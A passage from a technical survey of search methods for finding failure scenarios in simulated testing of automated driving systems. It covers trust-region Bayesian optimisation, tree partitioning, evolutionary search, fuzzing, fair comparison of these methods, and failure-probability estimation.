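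Researchers disagree about what the search does next. Eriksson and colleagues expected it to explore too much, because nearly all of the space looks equally uncertain. Hvarfner and colleagues proved nearly the opposite for expected improvement, which in this situation prefers a point close to the best run so far. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, showed how both can happen. The program maximizes the acquisition function by climbing from a list of starting candidates, but where the function is flat, it has no slope to climb. If the candidates are random, the next test is effectively random too. If the list also includes small variations on the best runs, the program usually picks one of those, and the search becomes local. A random search takes very long to hit a rare failure, and a local search stays near the first one it finds.

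### Trust regions

Eriksson and colleagues proposed TuRBO (trust region Bayesian optimisation), which gives up on modelling the whole space and searches inside a box that moves and changes size. For a search that runs one test at a time, it works like this:

1. Simulate some starting scenarios and centre a box on the most dangerous one. The base side length $L$ is 0.8 of each parameter's range.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. Stretch the box along parameters with long length-scales and narrow it along the others, keeping its volume at $L^d$.
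3. Draw a random function from the model (Thompson sampling) and simulate the scenario in the box where that function is highest. With more than 20 parameters, each candidate differs from the centre in about 20 of them.
4. If the result is the most dangerous so far, move the centre there. After three improvements in a row, double $L$, up to 1.6. After $d$ runs in a row without an improvement, halve it.
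5. When $L$ falls below 1/128, discard the box and start again elsewhere.

Seven halvings take $L$ from 0.8 to below 1/128. With ten parameters, the search therefore makes at least 70 runs without an improvement, or 14 minutes of runs at 12 seconds each, before it abandons a box. With 60 parameters, it makes at least 420 such runs.

TuRBO's search is local almost from the start. In 60 dimensions, a box that spans 80% of each parameter's range fills about 1.5 millionths of the space, and each halving of its sides divides its volume by $2^{60}$, about a billion billion. When Eriksson and colleagues restarted TuRBO 50 times on a 60-parameter route-planning problem for a rover, the restarts ended far apart, at solutions of varying quality.

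TuRBO can also run several boxes at once. It draws a random function for each box and simulates the point with the best drawn value across all boxes, so boxes with poor prospects receive few runs. On a 12-parameter physics problem, a single box sometimes got stuck at a poor local optimum, and five boxes together did best. The drawback for hazard search is that a box on a mild failure region loses its runs to a box on a severe one.

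Eriksson and colleagues also tested whether several small models predict better than one large model. They placed 20 boxes in a 14-parameter robot-control problem, sampled 200 points in each, and compared a separate Gaussian process per box with one fitted to all 4,000 points. The separate models predicted new points better in all 50 repetitions, and their fitted settings varied widely between boxes. Separate models suit driving, where the score may change slowly while the system brakes and sharply where it starts to swerve.

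Results from one box are not used in the others. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization over High-Dimensional Search Spaces* (2021) calls this an inefficient use of the budget and notes that earlier methods had gained little from using several boxes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trust-Region Bayesian Optimization via Newton Methods*, fit one Gaussian process to all the runs and derive a simple quadratic model from it for each box. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) keeps local models but combines their predictions.

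A more serious problem for hazard search is that TuRBO does not direct new boxes to unexplored regions. Das, Chakraborty and Mitra (2026) argue in *MTRBO* that TuRBO does not guarantee exploration, and they add a second box where the model is most uncertain. With many parameters, though, a model fitted to little data is almost equally uncertain everywhere, so the second box may be placed more or less at random.

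### Searching fewer coordinates

If the effective dimension is low, a search can work in a smaller space and convert each point back into a full scenario. Chen and colleagues review the main ways to do this. REMBO, one of these methods, multiplies a point with a few coordinates by a random matrix to get values for all the parameters. Many of these values fall outside the permitted ranges and have to be cut back to the nearest limit, so a speed of 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1. Too many tests then sit at the limits, which distorts the data the model learns from.

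Hashing avoids the cutting. It assigns each parameter at random to one of a few coordinates, with a random sign. All parameters on the same coordinate move together, so the search cannot vary them separately. Suppose a failure needs particular values of three parameters and the search uses eight coordinates. The three land on different coordinates in 66 per cent of random assignments. In the rest, at least two share a coordinate, and the search may be unable to reach the failure. With five independent assignments, the chance that this happens in all five falls to about 0.5 per cent, but the search has to divide its runs among them.

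Eriksson and colleagues used this arrangement, five assignments to eight coordinates, on a 14-parameter robot-pushing problem. It was among the better Bayesian methods they tested, but it performed worse than TuRBO and two older methods that don't use a Gaussian process.

Variable selection keeps the original parameters and tries to identify which ones matter. SAASBO does this with a prior, an assumption built into the model before it is fitted to data, that nearly all parameters have no effect. A parameter gets a short length-scale only if the results support it. Hvarfner and colleagues tested SAASBO on functions in which four or six parameters mattered and the rest had no effect. It did best on average, but it was so slow that they left it out of the tests with 1,000 parameters.

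The assumption is risky when a parameter matters only in combination with others. In the earlier example, a crash needed a low sun, a pale lorry and a wet road at once, so the first hundred runs would probably contain no such crash. SAASBO would then treat road wetness as irrelevant and be less likely to choose the runs that could correct this mistake.

Additive models instead assume that the score is a sum of functions that each depend on only a few parameters. The made-up side-wind score $s + 3yw$ has this form, with one function of speed and another of lane position and gust. The right groups of parameters can be hard to find. Chen and colleagues describe several ways to learn them from data, and a method that draws them at random because a wrongly learned grouping can mislead the search.

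### Is a standard Gaussian process enough?

In 2024, two papers argued that most of this machinery was unnecessary. Hvarfner and colleagues traced the failure of the standard method to its assumptions about length-scales. They reasoned that if distances grow with $\sqrt d$, the expected length-scales should too. The most likely length-scale under their prior is $0.5\sqrt{d/6}$, which equals 0.5 for six parameters. At that length-scale, two random scenarios have a typical correlation of about 0.14 however many parameters there are.

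With this one change, the standard method matched or beat TuRBO on tasks with 12 to 32 parameters. It did best on three of five larger tasks, including one with 6,392 parameters. SAASBO beat it on a vehicle-design task with 124 parameters. Hvarfner and colleagues still recommend specialised methods when the tester knows the special structure exists.

*Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) traced the problem to the fitting procedure. A program fits the length-scales by starting from a default value and following the gradient of the likelihood. With many parameters and the squared exponential kernel, that gradient can be too small for the computer to represent, so the length-scales stay at their default. Matérn kernels, whose correlations fall off more slowly with distance, were less affected.

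Papenmeier and colleagues replied in 2025 by asking why the simple methods worked. They agreed about the vanishing gradients. In one test they sampled ten points of a 1,000-parameter function with a true length-scale of 0.5, and after 500 steps the fitted length-scale was still at its default of 0.69. Starting the fit from longer length-scales solved this without any prior. But they attributed good results at around 1,000 parameters to local search near the best runs rather than to an accurate model of the space. They also showed that a function that varies quickly needs short length-scales, and a Gaussian process then cannot model it globally. A driving score that jumps when the system switches from braking to steering is probably such a function.

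*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a linear kernel matched the best methods on tasks with 60 to 6,000 parameters, after a geometric transformation that stops the search from running to the edges of the space. If a nearly linear model can do well on these tasks, they do not resemble a scenario space with separate failure regions for braking and for steering.

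Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, ask whether each parameter should have its own length-scale. The likelihood depends on the tested points only through the distances between them, and ten runs have 45 pairwise distances. With more than 45 parameters, some changes to the length-scales must therefore leave the likelihood unchanged, though they can still change the predictions for new points. One shared length-scale often gave better results, even when parameters differed in importance, but separate length-scales did better when the differences were very strong. That exception matters for driving, where road friction may determine the outcome in one scenario and have no effect in the next.

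Tang and Paulson (2026), in *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, found that the distance problem also occurs inside TuRBO's boxes. With 40 parameters and a length-scale of 0.5, two random points in a box with sides of 0.8 lie about 2.1 apart, or four length-scales, so the model treats them as unrelated. Once the box has shrunk to sides of 0.1, they lie half a length-scale apart, and the model becomes too smooth to capture detail. Making the expected length-scale proportional to $L\sqrt d$, where $L$ is the box's side length and $d$ is the number of parameters, fixes both problems. This version beat TuRBO and the scaled prior of Hvarfner and colleagues on three test functions with 50 and 100 parameters and on the rover problem.

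The standard method is therefore a much stronger baseline than it was in 2019, and a tester with 20 parameters should try it before anything more elaborate. But these comparisons score each method by the best value it finds, so they show which would reach a crash soonest and don't penalize a method for finding the same crash repeatedly.

### Dividing the space with a tree

Tree partitioning tries to search the whole space without fitting a single global model. *Learning Search Space Partition for Black-box Optimization using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Wang, Fonseca and Tian, 2020) introduced LaMCTS, the algorithm that got stuck on one of Holder-Table's four peaks in the earlier example. LaMCTS starts with random runs and sorts them into two clusters by position and score. A classifier then draws a boundary between the clusters, splitting the space into a promising part and an unpromising one.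 LaMCTS splits each part again once it holds enough runs, producing a tree whose leaves are small regions.

To choose the next test, LaMCTS walks down from the root and takes the child with the higher rating at every fork. The rating of child $B$ under parent $A$ is

$$\mathrm{UCB}(B) = \bar f_B + 2c_p\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n_A}{n_B}},$$

where $\bar f_B$ is the average score of the runs in $B$, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the runs in each. The square root is a bonus for regions with few runs, and the constant $c_p$ sets its size. In the chosen leaf, a local optimiser such as TuRBO picks the test. Wang and colleagues found that TuRBO with the tree outperformed TuRBO alone on simulated walking robots, with larger gains on the tasks with more parameters.

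Wu and colleagues found that this rating fails when there are several peaks because it counts runs and ignores how much space they cover. Suppose a region holds 12 runs, six in a child that fills 1 per cent of its volume and six in a child that fills the other 99 per cent. Both children get the same bonus, although the small one has been sampled 99 times as densely. If the small child also has the higher average, the search goes back to it, and the tree cuts it into ever smaller pieces.

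### LAMBDA

Wu and colleagues built LAMBDA to solve the black-box coverage problem within a fixed number of runs. It keeps the tree and corrects for sampling density. For every run $x$, LAMBDA estimates the density $\rho(x)$ of runs around it from the distance to its nearest neighbours, then weights the run by $1/\rho(x)$. Isolated runs therefore count for more when the classifier draws its boundaries and when LAMBDA averages the scores. If nine runs scoring 2 fall in a tenth of a region and one run scoring 0 falls in the rest, the plain average is 1.8 and the weighted average is 0.2.

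The bonus changes as well. It becomes

$$c_p \log_b\!\left(\frac{\bar\rho_A}{\bar\rho_B}\right), \qquad b = \frac{\max \bar\rho_{\text{child}}}{\bar\rho_A},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the weighted average density in a region. In the example with 12 runs, set the parent's volume to 1. The densities are then 12 for the parent, 600 for the small child and about 6 for the large one, and the base $b$ is 50. With $c_p = 1$, the small child gets a bonus of −1 and the large child one of +0.17. Regions that the search has already covered thoroughly now lose rating.

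LAMBDA's other change is beam search. LaMCTS follows one path down the tree to one leaf. LAMBDA compares all the leaves directly with the root and picks the best few, two in its smallest test and 15 in its five-parameter test. Several machines can then search different leaves at once, and the search no longer ignores every leaf outside one attractive branch. With one or two parameters, LAMBDA tests quasi-random points in the chosen leaves. With more, it runs Bayesian optimisation or TuRBO there.

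### Scoring coverage

To compare algorithms, Wu and colleagues needed a score for coverage. They take all the runs an algorithm has made, interpolate linearly between them, and use the result to predict which points of a fine grid fail. They then compare this predicted map with the true one. Precision $P$ is the share of predicted failures that are real, and recall $R$ is the share of real failures that the map predicts. The F2 score combines them as

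$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R},$$

which gives recall more weight, since overlooking a hazard is worse than raising a false alarm. A perfect map scores 1.

Computing the F2 score requires the true map, so the score can be used to rank algorithms on test problems but cannot be used to measure how complete a real search was. The score also measures volume, so if one of two failure regions holds 1 per cent of the failing points and a search misses it completely, the score can still be 0.99.

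| Method | Holder-Table, 2 parameters, 4 regions | Ripples, 5 parameters, 5 regions, 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | above 0.95 after 1,500 runs | 0.98 on average |
| TuRBO | best trial similar to LAMBDA's worst | 0.89 on average, 0.45 at worst |
| LaMCTS | about 0.25 | about 0.4 on average |
| Random search | 0.95 after about 50,000 runs | no region mapped |

On Holder-Table, random search needs 33 times as many runs as LAMBDA. On Ripples, which has five ball-shaped failure regions, Wu and colleagues put the factor at 6,000, based on an estimate of 300 million random runs that they extrapolated from a search of 100 million.

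The factor of 6,000 applies to mapping the failure regions accurately. Finding them is much easier. The function's formula implies that each ball fills roughly 1.5 millionths of the space, so random search would need about 1.5 million runs on average to hit all five. LAMBDA covered all five within 50,000 runs in every one of ten trials. A tester who wants one example of each kind of failure would therefore need at least about 30 times as many runs with random search. At 12 seconds a run, that is more than half a year instead of a week.

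TuRBO's results are the most instructive for safety work. Its best trial covered all five regions faster than LAMBDA, but its worst concentrated its runs in two of them. Even a perfect map of two out of five equal regions scores only $5 \times 0.4 / 4.4 = 0.45$. TuRBO's boxes search independently, so the regions they reach depend on chance. If every box were equally likely to end in any of the five regions, it would take 11.4 boxes on average to reach them all. Wu and colleagues ran five boxes at a time, matching the number of regions, which a tester on a real project would not know. The tester also could not tell a trial like the worst one from a trial like the best, since both return plenty of failures.

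### The car-following test

Wu and colleagues also tested LAMBDA on their car-following scenario, using the 33-hour grid of 10,000 runs as the true map. LAMBDA's map of the three main failure regions scored 0.94 after 3,000 runs, which took ten hours, and averaged 0.96 after 5,000 runs.

Random search also passed 0.9 within 5,000 runs. The large failure regions make the search easy and also raise the F2 score. If failures filled a third of the square, a map that marked every point as a failure would score 0.71. The test shows that LAMBDA works with a real simulator and a score with irregular edges. It gives no evidence that the density correction or the beam search helps with driving, because random search did nearly as well. Half as many runs as the grid used also produced only a slightly imperfect copy of the grid's map.

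### Beyond five parameters

The five-parameter function is a harder test of search, but it is easier than a driving scenario in other ways. Its failure regions are five balls of equal size, and the score rises smoothly towards each one apart from small ripples. A driving score may be flat over half the space or drop abruptly. Each parameter of Ripples also has the same role, so the test does not show how LAMBDA performs when 15 of 20 parameters are irrelevant.

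Parts of LAMBDA will probably work less well as parameters are added. Its density estimate relies on distances between neighbouring runs, which become large and similar in many dimensions. The tree in the five-parameter test was at most nine levels deep, so it had no more than 512 leaves, and halving the range of each of ten parameters would take 1,024. Wu and colleagues used a different exploration constant in each test (1, 0.8 and 0.25) and found that the value recommended for LaMCTS did not suit the five-parameter function. Without a true map, a tester has little basis for choosing the constant. Wu and colleagues name high-dimensional logical scenarios as future work.

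In *Memory-Guided Trust-Region Bayesian Optimization (MG-TuRBO) for High Dimensions*, Saroj, Regev and colleagues (2026) searched many parameters to make a traffic simulator realistic, not to find hazards. They adjusted the inputs of two simulated road networks until the simulated traffic counts matched the observed ones. The Chattanooga network had 14 parameters and the Nashville network had 84. They scored the mismatch with the GEH statistic, for which 0 is a perfect match and a simulated count of 110 against an observed 100 gives about 1.

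| Method | 14 parameters, 100 runs, median of 10 searches | 84 parameters, 1,500 runs, one search |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 3.1 to 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Standard Bayesian optimisation | 1.28 | worse than 4.8 |
| TuRBO | 1.01 | 3.2 |
| TuRBO with memory | 1.06 | 3.1 |

Each entry shows the result for the better of two acquisition strategies. Standard Bayesian optimisation fell from third place to last as the number of parameters grew, while trust regions stayed ahead. Saroj and colleagues did not give the standard method the longer length-scales that Hvarfner and colleagues recommend, so the result does not settle the dispute over it. The values 3.1 and 3.2 each come from a single search, so the gap between them could easily be chance.

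When a box collapses, TuRBO restarts at a random place. The version with memory instead groups all earlier runs into clusters, discards the clusters with poor results, and prefers those that contain a good result but few runs. It then restarts from the best point in the chosen cluster. This suits calibration, where one good setting is enough. In a hazard search, it would direct runs towards failures that an earlier run had already come near and would miss a small failure region that no run had touched, whereas a random restart has some chance of landing there.

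## Evolutionary search and fuzzing

Evolutionary algorithms search without a model of the score. They keep a population of scenarios, simulate each one, and build new scenarios by recombining and altering the most dangerous ones. Most of them use only the order of the scores, so a sudden drop in the score where the driving system switches from braking to steering does not disrupt the search. The time needed to choose the next test also does not grow with the number of past runs.

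The drawback of evolutionary search is that it needs many simulations. In *Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2019), Klischat and Althoff varied the positions, speeds and accelerations of three cars at an intersection, nine parameters in all. They ran 45 rounds of 90 scenarios. This took only 22 minutes because they scored each scenario by calculating how much road the ego vehicle could still reach without a collision, without running a driving system. The same 4,050 evaluations would take 13.5 hours on a simulator that takes 12 seconds a run.

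### One generation by hand

The cut-in from the start of the report has four parameters, so each concrete scenario is a list of four numbers. A real search would get the score from a simulator, but the initial time to collision (TTC) is enough for a calculation by hand.

| Scenario | Ego speed (m/s) | Other car's speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Lane change (s) | Starting TTC (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
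| A | 30 | 25 | 40 | 3 | 8.0 |
| B | 34 | 20 | 50 | 4 | 3.6 |
| C | 26 | 22 | 12 | 5 | 3.0 |
| D | 24 | 23 | 30 | 2 | 30.0 |

The simplest selection rule takes the two most dangerous scenarios, B and C, as parents. Crossover then cuts both lists at the same place and swaps the ends. Cutting after the second number gives child E the speeds of B and the rest of C, (34, 20, 12, 5), and child F the speeds of C and the rest of B, (26, 22, 50, 4).

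Mutation changes some of the numbers at random. Suppose it lengthens E's gap from 12 to 14 m and raises F's ego speed from 26 to 31 m/s. This gives TTCs of 1.0 seconds for E and 5.6 seconds for F. The program keeps the best four of the six scenarios, which are E, C, B and F, and repeats the process. After two new runs, the lowest TTC has fallen from 3.0 to 1.0 seconds.

Crossover worked so well here because B contributed a high closing speed, C a short gap, and the cut fell between the two. When a crash requires a particular gap at a particular speed, a child that takes its gap from one parent and its speed from the other will usually miss the combination, so the search has to rely on mutation alone to find it.

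Scenario E will probably be a parent in the next generation, and so will its children. After enough generations, nearly every scenario descends from E and the search has settled in one failure region. Evolutionary algorithms differ mainly in how they delay this convergence.

### Separate scores for separate requirements

A driving system has to meet several requirements at once, and adding their scores together can hide a near failure. Suppose five runs have these smallest distances to another vehicle and to a solid line that the car must not cross:

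| Run | To a vehicle (m) | To the line (m) | Sum | Pareto rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Q | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| R | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| S | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2 |
| T | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3 |

One run dominates another if it is at least as dangerous on every score and more dangerous on at least one. No run dominates P, Q or R, so they get rank 1. R dominates S, and S dominates T. Once the rank 1 runs are removed, no remaining run dominates S, so S gets rank 2 and T gets rank 3.

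NSGA-II, the most widely used algorithm of this kind, selects runs by rank and breaks ties by crowding distance. This tie-break favours runs whose neighbours have very different scores, and it always keeps the extremes. If NSGA-II could keep only two runs, it would keep P and Q. Selection by the sum would keep R instead of Q, even though Q came within 10 cm of the line.

*TESTNAV* (2026), a study of robustness testing outside driving, measured how quickly different search methods recover the full set of rank 1 tests. When that set was broad, Pareto selection scored 0.704, compared with 0.510 for random search and 0.557 for a greedy search on one combined score.

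Pareto ranking stops being useful when there are many scores. If ten scores are independent, one random scenario dominates another with probability $1/2^{10}$. In a population of 50, at least 95 per cent of the scenarios would then have rank 1 on average, so the ranking would barely help to choose between them. Ten is a realistic number of scores, since *LawBreaker* (2022), which tests driving systems against traffic laws, has 82 possible violations.

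Many-objective search treats each requirement as a separate target. It keeps the most dangerous scenario found so far for each requirement not yet violated, and stops targeting a requirement once it finds a violation. This amounts to falsification for a list of requirements, but it does not provide coverage, because the search does not look for a second failure region of a requirement after finding the first.

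### Fuzzing

Fuzzing comes from software security. A fuzzer feeds a program mutated inputs and keeps every input that makes the program execute new code. In driving tests, a fuzzer keeps a scenario because the driving system did something new, even if nothing dangerous happened, whereas an optimiser keeps a scenario because it was more dangerous than others. If a cut-in makes the ego vehicle overtake for the first time, the scenario is worth keeping even at a TTC of 6 seconds, because its mutants may expose a fault in overtaking.

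Researchers in the field use "fuzzing" more loosely, often to mean a genetic algorithm with a danger score. The earliest work in Zhong and colleagues' table is by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, who tested a forward collision warning system in 2016 by combining multi-objective search with neural networks that predicted the scores. In 2018 they used many-objective search to find failures that appear only when two driver-assistance functions operate together.

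AV-Fuzzer followed in 2020 and tested Baidu's Apollo. According to *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), it uses a genetic algorithm to find high-risk scenarios, then a local fuzzer to look for violations close to them. SAMOTA (2022) added surrogate models to many-objective search. *On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models* (2023) explains that SAMOTA's global search proposes the best test for each requirement not yet violated. Its local search groups the tests into clusters and fits a separate surrogate to each.

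Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023), in *BehAVExplor*, built a fuzzer in the stricter sense. It repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. Pick a seed scenario. A number called energy steers the choice and depends on how often the seed's mutants failed, how close it came to a violation, and how often the program has already picked it.
2. Mutate the routes of the other vehicles and the positions and speeds along them.
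3. Simulate the mutant, cut the ego vehicle's log into short windows, and assign each window to a cluster of similar behaviour. The run becomes a sequence of cluster labels.
4. Store the mutant as a failure if it failed. Otherwise keep it as a new seed if its sequence is far from all earlier ones, or if it came closer to a violation than its parent did.

The program never uses failures as seeds, so it does not generate new scenarios directly from a crash it has already found, although it can reuse the parent scenario that produced the crash.

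Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo for collisions, touching illegal lines and failing to reach the destination. Their fuzzer found 61.8 per cent more violations on average than the baselines, which were random testing, AV-Fuzzer and SAMOTA. It found 16 unique violations in all, and an average of 7.2 more unique violations than the best baseline. AV-Fuzzer was the strongest baseline, ahead of the newer and more elaborate SAMOTA.

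### Particles that push each other apart

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, argue that genetic algorithms converge too early in dense traffic and find the same few kinds of failure. Their alternative, PToP, uses Stein variational gradient descent, which moves a group of candidates called particles at the same time. Each step moves particle $x_i$ in the direction

$$\phi(x_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[k(x_j,x_i)\,\tau g_j + \beta\,\nabla_{x_j} k(x_j,x_i)\Big].$$

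$g_j$ is the slope of the predicted hazard at particle $j$, and $k$ is a kernel that is 1 for identical particles and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The term with $g_j$ moves particles towards higher predicted hazard, with a strength set by $\tau$, while the other term pushes them apart, with a strength set by $\beta$.

Two particles sit at 0 and 1 on a line, and the hazard rises to the right with a slope of 0.5 at both. Here $k$ is $e^{-\text{distance}^2}$, and $\tau$ and $\beta$ are 1. Without repulsion, both particles would move 0.34 to the right. With repulsion, the particle at 1 moves 0.71 to the right, and the particle at 0 moves 0.03 to the left.

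A simulator does not provide the slope, so it has to come from a model. Liang and colleagues train a small neural network during testing to predict, from a road user's starting position and heading relative to the ego vehicle, how hazardous that road user will be. Before this refinement, PToP chooses starting scenarios by adaptive random testing, which draws several random candidates and takes the one farthest from the scenarios already run.

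In PToP, each particle is a single road user. The method selects the five most hazardous of the 20 road users and adjusts three numbers for each. The repulsion between particles therefore spreads cars and cyclists around the ego vehicle within one scenario, but does not directly spread scenarios over the scenario space. The network also rates each road user separately, so it cannot represent a danger that two of them create together, such as a cyclist who swerves because of the car behind.

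Liang and colleagues ran 400 tests of Apollo in each of four simulated towns and repeated the experiment four times. Their results cover four ways of choosing the starting positions, all combined with a gradient method called KING that steered the other road users during the run. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation, meaning a collision, crossing a solid line, running a red light or standing still for no reason.

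| Starting positions | Town 1 | Town 4 | Town 7 | Town 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.00 | 15.19 | 26.13 | 17.13 |
| Genetic algorithm | 20.69 | 14.38 | 27.25 | 18.51 |
| Random, then particle refinement | 20.21 | 15.06 | 27.19 | 16.25 |
| Adaptive random, then particle refinement | 23.06 | 18.31 | 30.13 | 19.81 |

The genetic algorithm did no better than random starting positions in two towns and only slightly better in the other two. Particle refinement on random positions did worse than random positions alone in three towns, though it spread the violations over more of the map in three towns. The full method had the highest violation rate in all four towns, but the experiment reports no results for adaptive random testing without the particles, so the gain may come mostly from that simpler step.

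Liang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 27.68 per cent. This is the relative gain from 18.06 to 23.06 per cent in Town 1, over a baseline that combines a genetic algorithm with learned adversaries. In Town 10, the gains over both genetic baselines were not statistically significant.

### Collisions that look different but are the same

A search that keeps its candidates apart must measure the distance between them, and parameter space may be the wrong place to measure it. Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, compared two distance measures in an intersection where two vehicles follow fixed paths to the same exit. The three parameters were the vehicles' entry times and the speed of the other vehicle. The score was the smallest distance between the vehicles, or half the impact speed if they collided.

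Their genetic algorithm preserves variety by grouping scenarios into species. It goes through the population from most to least dangerous and makes a scenario the seed of a new species if it is far enough from all existing seeds. After crossover and mutation, it restores any seeds that their neighbourhoods have lost. Milder failure regions therefore survive even when a more severe one would otherwise take over the population.

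When Javanmardi and colleagues measured distance between parameters, the run they examined in detail ended with six species but only two kinds of conflict, both with one vehicle striking or nearly striking the other's side. They then measured distance by two angles at the most critical moment: the difference in heading, and the direction from the ego vehicle to the other one. This gave four species, each a different kind of conflict, including rear-end collisions that the parameter version had missed. In a roundabout, eight of the nine species found with parameters were the same kind of conflict, while the angles gave three distinct kinds.

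This result was partly guaranteed, because Javanmardi and colleagues score diversity by the same angles that guide their search. The ego vehicle drives at a constant 5 m/s and never reacts, so the example doesn't test a driving system. The example is also small: a population of 500 over 60 generations takes about 30,000 evaluations, enough to cover a full grid with 31 values for each of the three parameters. The lesson about distance still applies to larger spaces, since different entry times can lead to the same crash.

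### Thirty-three replays

Failure counts can be even more misleading when a search starts from known failures. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests driving and robot-control agents trained by trial and error. Its surrogate is a world model, a neural network trained on the agent's training log to predict how a test unfolds step by step. Given an untested configuration, the model predicts several complete runs and estimates the chance of failure.

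One test subject, DonkeyCar, steers a simulated car by camera along a road described by 24 numbers. Each method could propose 50 roads for the real simulator. A genetic algorithm that started from failures in the training log and scored roads with the world model produced an average of 36.8 failures per run, a success rate of 74 per cent. Of these, 33.0 were exact copies of failing roads already in the log. Only 3.8 were new, and these were nearly all alike, falling into an average of 1.1 clusters of similar behaviour.

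A much simpler method drew 3,000 candidate roads, ranked them with the same world model and simulated the top 50. It found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 clusters. The genetic algorithm found less than a third as many new failures, but by raw failure count it would almost certainly have looked about three times as good as ranking.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the world model was too accurate for this kind of search. It identified the dangerous area around each known failure so precisely that the genetic algorithm never left it, while less accurate surrogates let the search drift to other roads. On a parking task, the same genetic algorithm found 10.1 new failures against 6.6 for ranking, so the fault lies in the combination, not in genetic search itself.

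### What a fair comparison needs

In four studies, a new method beat AV-Fuzzer in a comparison run by the new method's developers. *SimADFuzz* (2024), for instance, reports 32 more violations than AV-Fuzzer and 27 more than DriveFuzz. Such results are weak evidence of which search algorithm is better unless the methods had the same task. *DriveFuzz* (2022) reports that AV-Fuzzer could not have found 26 of the 34 bugs DriveFuzz found. AV-Fuzzer moves only two other vehicles and checks only for collisions between vehicles, so no improvement in its search would have found them.

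Every comparison should include random testing on the same space. *Searching for test data with feature diversity* (2017) compared ten ways of generating varied test data, found random sampling surprisingly effective, and warned against using a genetic algorithm by default. The random baseline also has to draw from the right distribution. In the DonkeyCar experiment, random testing found fewer than one new failure in 50 roads, but the trained agent failed on 12.8 per cent of the logged roads that Xu and colleagues ran again, or about six in 50. The random roads were presumably easier than the logged ones.

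Search methods should be compared on equal simulation budgets that include the starting runs. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) gave AutoFuzz, an NSGA-II variant and AV-Fuzzer 240 runs each. The first two used 100 runs to collect seeds and 140 to search, while AV-Fuzzer, which has no seed stage, used all 240 to search. Over six repetitions, AutoFuzz found an average of 76 unique violations, the NSGA-II variant 51 and AV-Fuzzer 16. Methods that run the same number of simulations can still differ in computing time. On DonkeyCar, a hill-climbing search took 30 to 40 hours to propose and check its 50 roads, while ranking took less than half an hour.

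Randomized searches need to be repeated, and four repetitions are too few for some statistical tests. Many of these studies use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods by the differences between paired runs. With four pairs, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^4 = 0.125$, even if the new method does better in every pair. The test needs at least six pairs to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, with a minimum p-value of 0.031. The comparison of PToP with its baselines had four pairs, and Liang and colleagues used a t-test, which assumes that the differences are normally distributed.

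A comparison of search methods should count each distinct failure once, under a definition that favours none of the methods. Xu and colleagues discard replays, group the remaining failures by how the run unfolded, and use the same clusters for every method. Because the number of clusters is arbitrary, they repeat the count for every number from 2 to 40. On DonkeyCar, several baselines covered more clusters than the world model when there were few clusters and fewer when there were many, so testing only one number of clusters could have put either the world model or those baselines ahead.

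Incompatible software has made this work harder. AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor both run on LGSVL, a discontinued simulator, and they describe scenarios differently. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) moved the field's tools onto a shared platform built on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Scenarios from different methods can be translated into Drivora's single format, which is made of low-level settings such as waypoints and start times. The format is called OpenScenario, but it is not the industry file format OpenSCENARIO. A tester can combine any of 12 driving systems with any of five testing methods, and change the mutation, the score or the selection rule separately.

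Drivora also runs many simulations in parallel, and the number of scenarios per hour grows almost in proportion to the number of simulators. This suits evolutionary search, which can simulate a whole generation at once. Several vehicles in one simulation can use the same driving system. In one such test, three of them blocked each other, which could not have happened with a single automated vehicle. Cheng, Briand and Zhou have so far shown only individual violations, and plan to compare the testing methods systematically.

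## Rare-event sampling and the estimation of failure probability

Rare-event sampling estimates the failure probability $P$, which is how often the system would crash in traffic. It draws dangerous scenarios more often than traffic would produce them, then corrects the crash count for how much more often it drew each one. An evolutionary search also favours dangerous scenarios but makes no such correction, so its crash count does not estimate $P$.

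### The error of plain Monte Carlo

The uncorrected method, plain Monte Carlo estimation, draws $N$ scenarios from the traffic distribution $p(x)$, simulates them and divides the number of failures by $N$. Each run counts as 1 with probability $P$ and as 0 otherwise, so one run has variance $P(1-P)$ and the average of $N$ independent runs has variance $P(1-P)/N$. Dividing the square root of this by $P$ gives the relative error,

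$$\frac{1}{P}\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-P}{NP}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{NP}} .$$

$NP$ is the expected number of failures, so a hundred failures give a relative error of 10 per cent, however many runs it took to collect them. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 times the relative error to either side of the estimate, so a precision of 20 per cent requires 96 failures, the number used in the mileage argument.

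Brute-force sampling works if the simulator is fast enough. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports 5,020 failures in about 800 million runs of a simplified intersection, or about six per million. The runs took three weeks, but would have taken about 300 years on a simulator that needed 12 seconds for each.

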